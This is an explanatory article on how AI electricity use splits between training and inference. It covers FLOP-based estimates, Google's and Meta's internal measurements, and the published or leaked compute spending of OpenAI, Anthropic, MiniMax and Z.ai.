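# How AI's energy use divides between training and inference

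## What counts as training and what counts as inference

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems use electricity in two stages, training and inference. In training, a developer builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images or other data. In inference, the developer or a customer runs the finished model to answer questions, write code or sort photographs. Both take place in data centres, mostly on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A meter at the edge of the site records only their combined electricity use.

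The split between training and inference matters to anyone planning power supplies. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a literature review, notes that operators can often schedule training for hours when the grid is clean, or place it in a region with low emissions, but have to run inference when users ask for it. Google found that inference used about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy in 2019–2021. Other published figures are much higher or much lower, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each source counts and which unit it uses.

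### The two terms and the fraction

A model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a loop of feeding training data through the model, evaluating its predictions and adjusting its parameters. Training is computing that sets or changes a model's parameters. When energy use is divided only into training and inference, training also includes experiments and failed runs, unless a source says otherwise. The final training run produces the released version of the model. It is one part of R&D compute, which covers all the computing a company uses to develop models: experiments, data generation, models it never releases, and final training runs.

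Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, for customers or inside the company. The parameters stay as they are.

The inference share is inference divided by training plus inference. Sources fill in that fraction with four different quantities:

- energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours)
- power capacity, in gigawatts (GW), the rate at which the equipment can draw electricity
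- computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs
- money

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, broke down its computing costs in dollars when it filed to sell shares. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each large developer uses. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes this from the capacity a developer owns, because some developers rent most of the computing power they use.

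One company can have four different inference shares in the same year. The figures below are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Quantity | Training | Inference | Inference share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 60 | 40 | 40% | starting point |
| Energy | 60 | 80 | 57% | inference takes twice the energy per FLOP |
| Power capacity | 67 | 133 | 67% | over the year, training hardware averages 90% of its maximum draw and inference hardware 60% |
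| Money | 133 | 133 | 50% | training capacity costs twice as much per unit |

In practice, energy per FLOP depends on how old the chips are and how heavily they are used. Capacity overstates energy use when a company installs enough hardware for its busiest hour and leaves some of it idle at night. Prices vary with the contract. Anthropic's $9.9 billion of computing and infrastructure expenses in the third quarter of 2026 included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which cost markedly more than the same computing under multi-year agreements, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

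Cooling can also change the split between training and inference. Engineers express a data centre's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the whole facility's electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. If training and inference share the same buildings, PUE cancels out of the fraction. If they run in separate buildings, it can shift the result. For example, if both use the same energy at the servers, a PUE of 1.1 for training and 1.4 for inference gives inference 56% of the total. Measurement boundaries like this one differ between sources, so *TokWatt* (2026), an open database of 134 estimates of inference energy, records the boundary for its entries.

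### Counting operations

For language models, outsiders can estimate computation more easily than energy. These models process text in tokens, units that are often a short word or part of one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that passing one token forward through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, because each parameter enters into one multiplication and one addition. Training needs a backward pass as well, to work out how each parameter should change. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, since, as the derivation in *CWM* (2025) has it, the chip must compute gradients for both the parameters and the inputs. The total is 6N per training token. So:

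- training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP
- processing T tokens in use takes about 2NT FLOP

The carbon-estimation tool *LLMCarbon* (2023) uses the same pair of formulas. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for any one token, N should be the number of active parameters. OpenAI's figures for GPT-3 (2020) are consistent with the training formula. The model's 175 billion parameters and 3.14 × 10^23 training FLOP imply about 300 billion training tokens, the number OpenAI gave.

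Inference has used as much computation as the final training run when 2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D, whatever the model's size. The inference share of computation for one model is T / (T + 3D), which is 25% after D inference tokens, 50% after 3D and 75% after 9D. T includes users' prompts as well as the answers, a convention that *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) also follows.

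Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on training a model with 200 billion active parameters. Dividing 10^26 by 6 × 200 billion gives D, the number of training tokens, as about 83 trillion. Inference compute would match training compute after the model had served about 250 trillion tokens, which would take 250 days at one trillion tokens a day and almost seven years at 100 billion a day. Epoch AI made a similar comparison in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, using Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. With models trained on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and each training token requiring about three times as much compute as a generated token, it found that a year of inference used compute on the same order as a year of training.

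A run of 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable example. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives about that figure for recent frontier training, though it may be high for some developers. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The statement accompanied Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and is reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan's statement is limited to single runs and to most released models, however. He still calls computing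 perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The 2N rule omits the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, this extra work equals 2N once the context is twelve times the model's internal width, or 120,000 tokens for a width of 10,000. A short chat stays far below that length, but an agent (a system in which a model carries out a task over many steps) working through a large body of code may reach it, and each token then takes about twice the computation.

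### From operations to electricity

The example's energy use can be estimated by assuming that each accelerator delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak rate of an Nvidia H100, and accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including all overheads. The run then needs 2.5 × 10^11 accelerator-seconds, or about 69 million accelerator-hours, and uses about 0.1 TWh. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would finish the run in 29 days while drawing 140 megawatts.

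The estimate of 1.4 kilowatts per GPU is on the cautious side. Newkirk and colleagues found that a server with eight H100s drew on average no more than 76% of its rated 10.2 kilowatts in training, or at most 0.97 kilowatts per GPU before cooling. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives a PUE of 1.21 for a French H100 cluster. Multiplying the two yields about 1.2 kilowatts per GPU, and at that power the run would use 0.08 TWh. The remaining 0.2 kilowatts or so allows for storage, networks and idle machines.

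The assumption about chip speed is riskier, and estimates that ignore utilisation are unreliable. *Carbontracker* (2020) assumed that the chips ran at their peak rate throughout and estimated that training GPT-3 took 189 megawatt-hours (MWh). Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, used OpenAI's measurements of actual speed and power and estimated 1,287 MWh, almost seven times as much for the same number of operations. At GPT-3's measured efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 0.4 TWh instead of 0.1 TWh.

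Ostrovsky writes that the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is roughly 0.05 TWh if the comparison covers only electricity, or closer to 0.3 TWh if it includes all the fuel the town burns.

The break-even at 3D tokens is for operations; for electricity it usually comes sooner, because generating text yields fewer FLOP per joule than training. In training, and in reading a prompt, the chip processes many tokens at once and stays busy. It generates answers one token at a time and has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one, so much of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it still draws power. Sardana and colleagues put utilisation at 40–60% of peak in training and as low as 1% in generation.

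The difference in energy is less than fiftyfold because a waiting chip draws less power than a busy one, and operators can serve many users in one batch and store parameters at lower precision, which reduces the energy per operation. But inference still uses more energy per FLOP than training. If it uses three times as much, break-even in the example falls from 250 trillion tokens to 83 trillion, or from 250 days to 83. Costs follow the same pattern. For a model of 70 billion parameters expected to serve 2 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues calculated that the usual balance of model size and training data wastes only 1.3% of total operations but costs 36% more than the cheapest design of equal quality.

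### One model's lifetime and one company's year

A single model is trained once, but its inference energy keeps adding up, so the ratio between the two depends on the period counted. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) compares a reported 7,200 MWh for training GPT-4 with the model's daily use and concludes that ten days of inference use more energy than the training. If daily use stayed constant, inference would account for about 50% of that model's combined training and inference energy after ten days, 75% after thirty and 97% after a year.

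*Reducing the Carbon Impact of Generative AI Inference (today and in 2035)* (2023), by Andrew Chien and co-authors, gives a much larger multiple, with inference at the volume of a search engine using 1,386 times the energy of training GPT-3. If the training took 1,287 MWh, that is about 1.8 TWh. The period is most plausibly a year, because at an assumed ten billion queries a day, 1.8 TWh over a year comes to 0.5 watt-hours per query, close to the 0.6 that Ostrovsky gives for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot. Over a month it would be about 6. The multiple is also large in large part because GPT-3 is a small model. The same 1.8 TWh would cover only about eighteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

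A company's annual share is a different fraction because it compares a year of inference on all its models with a year of training, including the training of models that nobody uses yet. Suppose the developer in the example serves one trillion tokens a day all year, which takes 1.46 × 10^26 FLOP, and completes one final training run. Inference makes up 59% of the computation. If the developer also runs experiments that together use three times as much computation as the final run, which is plausible because experiments usually outweigh final runs, the share falls to 27%. Even then, the model's inference exceeds the computation used in its final training run well within the year.

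### Work that fits both descriptions

Some training involves running the model to generate output, as inference does. The largest example is probably reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it heavily for reasoning models, which write long intermediate working before they answer. In *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as its initial training, but said that such training was growing fast. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments.

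*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts the compute for generating answers, called rollouts, separately from the compute for the forward and backward passes that follow. In the simplest case, a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOP to generate each token and 6N to train on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. If generation uses three times as much energy per FLOP as the training passes, it accounts for half of the electricity. Rollouts belong with training because the parameter update cannot happen without them, but an outsider who classifies work by what the chips are doing will count them as inference.

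Generating synthetic data, which is text one model writes for training another, is also hard to classify, because the model writing the text does not change. Evaluation, in which staff test a model, raises the same difficulty. Both are R&D compute, but a split into only training and inference may count them as either.

Staff use is even harder to classify. When an Anthropic engineer has Claude write code for the next Claude, the company is running a trained model to produce outputs, which is inference by definition, but its accounts may well record it as research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers report how they allocate computing. It estimated that AI-led research and development took about 12% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work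 Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. That 12% may include experiments that the AI launched as well as the running of the model itself.

These choices can greatly change the share of energy attributed to inference. Suppose a company uses 40% of its energy to serve customers, 10% for staff use, 5% for synthetic data and evaluation, 15% to generate rollouts, and 30% for all other training. Its inference share is 40% if only customer use counts, 50% if staff use is added, 55% if synthetic data and evaluation are added too, and 70% if everything that is mechanically inference counts, including rollouts.

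## Energy measured inside Google and Meta

A company can measure the split between training and inference directly only if it knows which job each of its machines is running. Other researchers most often cite internal figures from Google and Meta, and both sets date from before ChatGPT.

Outside estimates can be badly wrong. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts estimated that one of Google's neural architecture searches, in which software tries out many model designs to find a good one, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) gives the actual figure as 3.2 tonnes. The researchers had assumed that Google ran the search on older chips in an average data centre, and that it tested full-size models when it had used small stand-ins.

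### Google's three weeks in April

The same paper gives what it describes as the first report by a very large data-centre operator of the share of its energy that goes to machine learning. The researchers calculated the share retroactively, using data for one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

The team first took the energy used by every TPU and GPU in Google's data centres, including their dedicated servers and networking equipment and the data-centre overheads. These chips handled virtually all of Google's training and most of its inference, and Google could distinguish training runs from inference runs. The remaining inference ran on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. The team used Google-Wide Profiling, a system that records which software is running on the company's processors, to estimate how much CPU time went to the code libraries used for inference. They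 then converted that time into energy using readings from power sensors on the servers. They added nothing for training on CPUs alone, because Google did no significant amount of it.

Machine learning accounted for 10–15% of Google's total energy use in all three years measured, with about three-fifths of that going to inference and two-fifths to training. The measurement covers research, development and testing as well as production, so the training figure includes experiments. Patterson and colleagues attribute the larger inference share to Google services with billions of users. Their earlier paper, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, had used a more lopsided split of 10% training and 90% inference as an illustration, after citing a claim by Amazon about demand in the cloud.

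Machine learning also accounted for 70–80% of Google's floating-point operations. At the midpoints of the two ranges, it performed about 20 times as many operations per unit of energy as the rest of the company's computing. Much of that other computing, such as storing files or delivering web pages, involves little floating-point arithmetic, while TPUs are designed to do such arithmetic using little energy. Memory access also matters, since it takes about 6,000 times the energy of a 16-bit operation to access main memory once, according to Patterson and colleagues. Using FLOP to estimate energy would have assigned about three-quarters of Google's electricity to machine learning, when the true figure was about an eighth.

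Google used 15.4 TWh in 2020. If machine learning took 15% of that, it used 2.3 TWh, about 1.4 TWh for inference and 0.9 TWh for training. If it took 10%, inference used about 0.9 TWh and training 0.6 TWh. The higher estimates match the ceilings in Patterson's slide deck *Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning* (2022), which puts inference at under 9% of Google's energy and training at under 6%. The true machine-learning total for 2020 was probably near the top of the range. An earlier version of the paper by Patterson and colleagues put Google's machine-learning server energy that year at about 2.4 TWh, six times their upper bound of 0.4 TWh for machine learning on all the world's mobile phones.

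Large language models accounted for very little of the training energy. GLaM, which the paper describes as the largest language model trained in 2021, took 456 MWh, so 0.9 TWh would have covered about 2,000 such runs. Most of the energy must have gone to many other jobs, including experiments. The architecture search that outsiders had overestimated used 7.5 MWh and emitted over 1,300 times as much carbon as training the resulting model once.

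### Errors and limits in Google's figure

Patterson and colleagues acknowledge three sources of error:

- Some of the inference libraries also serve software that has nothing to do with machine learning. The team counted all of this CPU time as inference, so the error raises the inference share.
- Some host CPUs, which feed data to the accelerators, may appear twice, once with the accelerators and again in the profiling. The second count falls under inference and also raises its share.
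- Some GPUs were drawing graphics. This inflates the machine-learning total, but its effect on the split depends on whether Google's records classed those jobs as training or inference.

These errors would have to be large to overturn the result. Of every 100 units of machine-learning energy, Google assigned 60 to inference. If 10 of those 60 were not machine-learning energy and were removed from the total, the inference share would be 56%. It would fall to half only if 20 were removed, a third of the inference energy Google counted. That seems unlikely, since most inference ran on TPUs and GPUs.

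The paper's measurements leave out ordinary servers that store and prepare training data, a possible bias it does not list among its errors. If that work counts as part of training, leaving it out also makes the inference share too high. Three-fifths is therefore more likely to be slightly too high than too low for the weeks measured.

It is harder to judge whether those weeks represent whole years. Google's blog post *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022) presents the split as annual, but the underlying data cover three weeks, all in the same month. The week in 2020 also fell during the first pandemic lockdowns, when people were using online services in unusual ways. The split was about the same in all three weeks, which is some reassurance.

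### Meta's different shares

Meta's figures come from *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021), a study by the company's researchers. It gives several splits in three different units. The table shows them beside Google's, with experimentation counted as training.

| Scope | Unit | Training | Inference | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all machine learning, one April week a year, 2019–2021 | energy | 40 | 60 | 60% |
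| Meta, all AI infrastructure | power capacity | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Meta, language model for translation | carbon from operation | 35 | 65 | 65% |
| Meta, five recommendation models | carbon from operation | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Meta, one recommendation model (RM1), data processing left out | energy | 29 | 40 | 58% |
| Meta, RM1, data processing counted as training | energy | 60 | 40 | 40% |

All of Meta's figures are approximate. The 30% of capacity for training consists of 10% for experimentation and 20% for training proper. The researchers calculated the carbon figures by multiplying measured energy by the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply, so the carbon shares equal the energy shares only if training and inference ran on equally clean grids.

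The type of model explains part of the spread. Recommendation models choose which posts or products to show a user, and they go out of date quickly. Meta therefore keeps adjusting their parameters with recent data while they are in service, which Wu and colleagues call online training. This continued training uses enough energy that the totals for training and inference are about equal. Translation models need less frequent updates. According to the paper, Facebook retrained them weekly, while it retrained its search models hourly. This probably helps explain why inference took a larger share of the energy for the language model.

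Engineering also changes inference's share. Wu and colleagues describe how Meta cut the resources needed to serve the language model by a factor of more than 800. Storing frequently used results reduced them by a factor of 6.7, moving from CPUs to GPUs by another 10.1, and lower numerical precision and custom software together by another 12. The custom software accounted for a factor of five. If the 65% describes the model after all this work, then without the custom software, and with training unchanged, inference would have made up about 90% of the model's footprint.

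Inference's share of RM1's energy depends on whether data processing counts as training. RM1 uses 31% of its energy for data processing, 29% for experimentation and training, and 40% for inference. If data processing is left out, inference's share rises to 58%. Google's measurement appears closer to this narrower definition, and its 60% for inference is almost the same.

The six models accounted for the vast majority of the computing that Meta used for inference. Any weighted average of their inference shares must lie between 50% and 65%, a range that includes Google's figure. Meta's overall inference share could be lower, because the six models may not account for most of its training. The shares cannot be converted into terawatt-hours, because the paper gives Meta's total data-centre electricity use in 2020 (7.17 TWh) but not how much of it went to AI.

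Some later papers cite a much lower inference share for Meta. *Power Hungry Processing* (2023) reports that Meta attributed about one-third of its machine-learning carbon footprint to inference. No split in the table matches that figure. The closest numbers are RM1's 40% and the language model's 35%, but the 35% is the model's training share. Newkirk and colleagues also give 35% as the low end of historic estimates of the inference share, but their figure comes from a study of BLOOM, an openly released language model, not from Meta.

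### From capacity to energy

Meta's 70% is the highest share in the table and the only one that is a share of capacity, so inference's share of energy may differ. If inference hardware used, on average, about 64% as much of its capacity as training hardware did, inference would use 60% of the energy. At 43% as much, it would use half.

Evidence from Google suggests that inference hardware does spend more time waiting than training hardware. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) measured the share of each job's time on Google's TPUs that it spent making progress. This share tended to be higher for training jobs than for jobs serving users, most likely because user demand rises and falls. By itself, this would put inference's share of energy below its share of capacity.

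However, Meta's research machines were also underused. Wu and colleagues found that most experiments used only 30–50% of their GPUs' capability, which would lower training's energy use relative to its capacity. Meta could also use up to a quarter of its web servers for other work in quiet hours, including training, so some training energy may have been used on machines outside the training allocation. Without the average power draw of each group of machines, there is no reliable way to convert the 70% into an energy share.

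The capacity figures show the trend better. Over a year and a half, Meta's training capacity grew 2.9-fold and its inference capacity 2.5-fold, so training's share rose slowly even though the company was making trillions of predictions a day. If inference had 70% of the capacity at the end of that period, it had about 73% at the start. *Chasing Carbon* (2020) reports a similar pattern at Facebook somewhat earlier, with fourfold growth in training hardware and 3.5-fold growth in inference hardware in under two years.

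### No later measurement found

A search for newer measured splits from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon found none, although it did not cover all the disclosures of the last three. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) covers only inference, reporting the energy its Gemini chatbot uses per prompt. In another recent Google publication, Wongpanich and colleagues sort the company's work into training, real-time serving and bulk inference, meaning large batches that no user is waiting for. They explain that the mix of work guides how many training and inference chips Google deploys, so the company evidently tracks the mix. But the breakdowns they chart by chip type, job size and software do not give the energy split.

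The figures from 2019–2021 are out of date. Newkirk and colleagues note that they predate widespread consumer use of language models, and that the advertising and recommendation systems of the time needed little computation compared with today's leading models. Chatbots and agents have since added a great deal of inference.

Training has changed just as much. At Meta, 99% of production training jobs took no more than 125 GPU-days, whereas the 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example takes about 2.9 million accelerator-days and draws 140 megawatts for a month. By the upper estimate, all of Google's machine learning averaged about 260 megawatts in 2020. Adding that one run to Google's 2020 load would have cut the inference share from 60% to 39% while it ran, so measurements from a single week in April would no longer reliably represent the year.

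## What AI developers spend on each

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish how their electricity use divides between training and inference. Their computing bills are easier to learn about, because investors' documents leak to journalists and companies that sell shares must file accounts. Both companies rent most of their computing power from cloud providers. An hour of rented chip time uses a fairly predictable amount of electricity, so the split in spending is a rough guide to the split in energy use.

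### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from reports in The Information and The New York Times. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure covered only part of the cost because OpenAI was spreading it over several years, so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. Inference then accounts for 26% of spending, or 29% if the inference figure is rounded up to $2 billion.

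The two-year assumption makes only a modest difference. Counting research at $1 billion gives an inference share of 31%, and counting it at $3 billion gives 23%. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a higher figure of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, which would give 32%. Epoch's reconstruction relies on documents from September 2024, so its figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

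Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even, though the underlying figures suggest slightly more than half for inference. Sevilla and colleagues start from OpenAI's revenue of $13.1 billion and its reported gross margin of 33%, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving users. These figures imply that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference, or 55% of the $16 billion it reportedly spent on computing that year. Elsewhere in the article, they assume that 40% of compute goes to inference, which would be only $6.4 billion. The 40% may date from before March 2026, when they raised their estimate of inference costs.

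On these figures, OpenAI's inference spending grew almost fivefold in a year, while its R&D compute spending grew by less than 50%. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, but Epoch AI's September update does not break that sum down.

### Anthropic's bill

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts inference at 40% of the total. The Information reported the training figure, which Epoch took to cover all R&D compute. Epoch derived the inference figure from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, treating the remaining 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. A margin of 30% would put the inference share at 43%, and a margin of 50% would put it at 35%. The share also depends on which costs Anthropic includes in its margin. If the company books free users' requests as marketing, for example,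 the true inference share is higher.

Later accounts support Epoch's total of $6.8 billion. Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to the investor-data site Sacra. That leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a plausible rise from $2.0 billion in the third. The accounts don't show whether the split between training and inference is right.

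Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The filing reports $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure is a single line item, and Sacra notes that it includes spending on more than serving customers, so dividing it by revenue does not show what share of revenue goes to inference.

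Epoch's 2025 method doesn't work for this period. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion, so a 40% margin would mean it spent $9.8 billion on inference, more than its whole computing bill. Its margin on computing must have been at least 45%, even if it had spent nothing on R&D.

Downing's article reports that the filing also breaks down computing costs and that most of the compute goes to R&D. If that was true of spending in the first half of 2026, inference cost less than $4.5 billion, or less than half of computing spending. The margin on computing would then have been above 72%. The 85% margin in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* would fit, but it is not safe to calculate an inference share from that figure without knowing which costs it covers.

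### Final training runs are a small part of R&D

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table combines their figures, as compiled by Epoch AI, with those for OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column shows what the inference share would be if only final training runs counted as training.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference | Inference share of spending | Share against final runs only |
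|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 79% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $7 billion | about $9 billion | 50–55% | no estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | no estimate |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 54% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 29% |

The last column uses estimates from Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). They found that final training runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

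Denain and Wu took R&D spending from the companies' accounts and leaked figures, but they had to estimate the cost of most final training runs. They converted each model's training FLOP into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips at 25% of peak speed, this gives about 112 million chip-hours, or $225 million at $2 an hour. Their main ranges are 15–35% of peak speed and $1.50–$3 an hour, so the same run could cost from $120 million to $560 million.

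MiniMax's percentage is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's percentage is probably too high because its R&D figure includes computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns or leases. Even so, final runs would have to cost several times the central estimates to account for most R&D compute spending at OpenAI or Z.ai.

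Comparing a model's use with its final training run is therefore a poor way to estimate a developer's total energy use. In 2024, OpenAI's inference cost almost four times as much as its final training runs, but only about a third as much as all its R&D compute. The earlier claim that ten days of GPT-4 inference use more energy than training the model also counts only the final run. If that run used a tenth of the R&D energy behind GPT-4, inference would take a hundred days to use as much energy as all that R&D.

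### From dollars to electricity

Electricity is a small part of developers' spending. OpenAI had 0.6 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If capacity grew at a steady rate and ran at full power, it used about 10 TWh in 2025. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $0.8 billion, or 5% of the $16 billion bill. Most of the rest pays for chips, buildings and the cloud providers' profits, so price changes can alter the spending split without changing the energy split.

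Inference's share of energy differs from its share of spending if a dollar spent on inference uses more or less energy than a dollar spent on R&D. If inference has a share s of spending and uses r times as much energy per dollar as R&D, its share of energy is rs / (rs + 1 − s). With an even split of spending, inference takes 56% of the energy if r is 1.25 and 44% if r is 0.8. Inference made up 26% of OpenAI's spending in 2024. For it to have used 60% of the energy, the share Google measured in 2019–2021, r would have to be more than four.

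Lower chip utilisation in experiments raises r. Denain and Wu point out that researchers' chips sit idle between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging. A dollar spent on experiments therefore buys fewer operations, and somewhat less electricity, than a dollar spent on a final run. Idle time in inference hardware lowers r. Utilisation alone is unlikely to make r as large as four.

Rental prices could have a larger effect. The expensive short-term commitments described earlier made up about half of Anthropic's computing bill in the third quarter of 2026. They helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

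Nearly identical spending splits can correspond to very different energy splits. Suppose Anthropic's short-term computing cost twice as much per unit of energy as the rest. If Anthropic used all of it for inference and everything else for R&D, inference would be 51% of spending but only 34% of energy. If it used the short-term computing for R&D and everything else for inference, inference would be 49% of spending and 66% of energy. The real allocation is probably less extreme than either case.

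Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, which gives an idea of how far prices can rise. Colossus 1 alone has computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, so the price is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour. The usual price in Epoch's 2024 estimates was about $2.

The type of chip also affects how much energy each dollar of spending uses. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and that its software assigns work among them. Epoch AI says Trainium2 is cheaper than newer Nvidia chips but less energy-efficient. A dollar spent on Trainium2 may therefore lead to more electricity use than a dollar spent on those Nvidia chips. If so, whichever of training or inference uses more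 Trainium2 will have a larger share of energy use than of spending.

### Inference missing from the bill

Estimates of inference spending can leave out free users, even though the company pays for their computing. OpenAI spent around $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025 and about $4 billion serving free ones, according to figures that Sevilla and colleagues take from The Information. They suspect that OpenAI counted inference for free users as marketing, because it reported $2 billion in marketing costs for the first half of 2025 after spending only $300 million on sales and marketing in all of 2024. Counting only paying users would reduce OpenAI's 2025 inference share from 55% to about 38%. The higher figure is the better guide to energy use because free users' requests also use electricity.

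Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models is harder to count because it does not appear on OpenAI's bill. Microsoft licenses the models for its Copilot products and sells access to them through its Azure cloud. Epoch AI estimates that including this inference would increase OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound. If OpenAI's compute were otherwise split evenly between training and inference, the inference share would rise to 60%, or to 67% at the upper bound. For 2024, Epoch AI thought Microsoft's inference cost might be smaller than OpenAI's. If the two were equal, the inference share that year would rise from 26% to 42%.

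Cloud companies also run Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this would add roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute. If the whole addition is inference, and spending follows compute, Anthropic's 2025 inference share would rise from 40% to about 52%. These adjustments are rough, but they all raise the inference share. Any estimate of the energy a company's models use should include them, but an account of the computing the company controls can leave them out.

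### From these companies to the world

The two large developers with known spending splits, OpenAI and Anthropic, use only a small part of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10–15%. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed, so these percentages are not shares of electricity use.

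Most of the uncertainty in OpenAI's share comes from the world total. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but some had not yet been installed. A delay of one quarter between sale and use would leave 16 million in operation, and a delay of two quarters would leave 12 million. Epoch AI's later estimates for five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million total or 51% of the 12 million total.

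Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it serves other purposes. Google allocates about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers, including companies using its Gemini models. Meta's compute was split about equally between advanced AI models and recommendation systems in mid-2025, according to outside estimates, and the company has since moved further towards advanced models. Epoch AI says its estimates of how both companies allocate compute are uncertain.

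The rest of the world's AI computing could have a very different split. Companies that run openly released models without training their own do only inference, while Z.ai spent about twenty times as much on R&D compute as on inference. Growth also affects the split, because a developer pays to train its next model before that model has any users. Anthropic's computing expense has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Companies that are growing more slowly may devote a larger share of their computing to inference.

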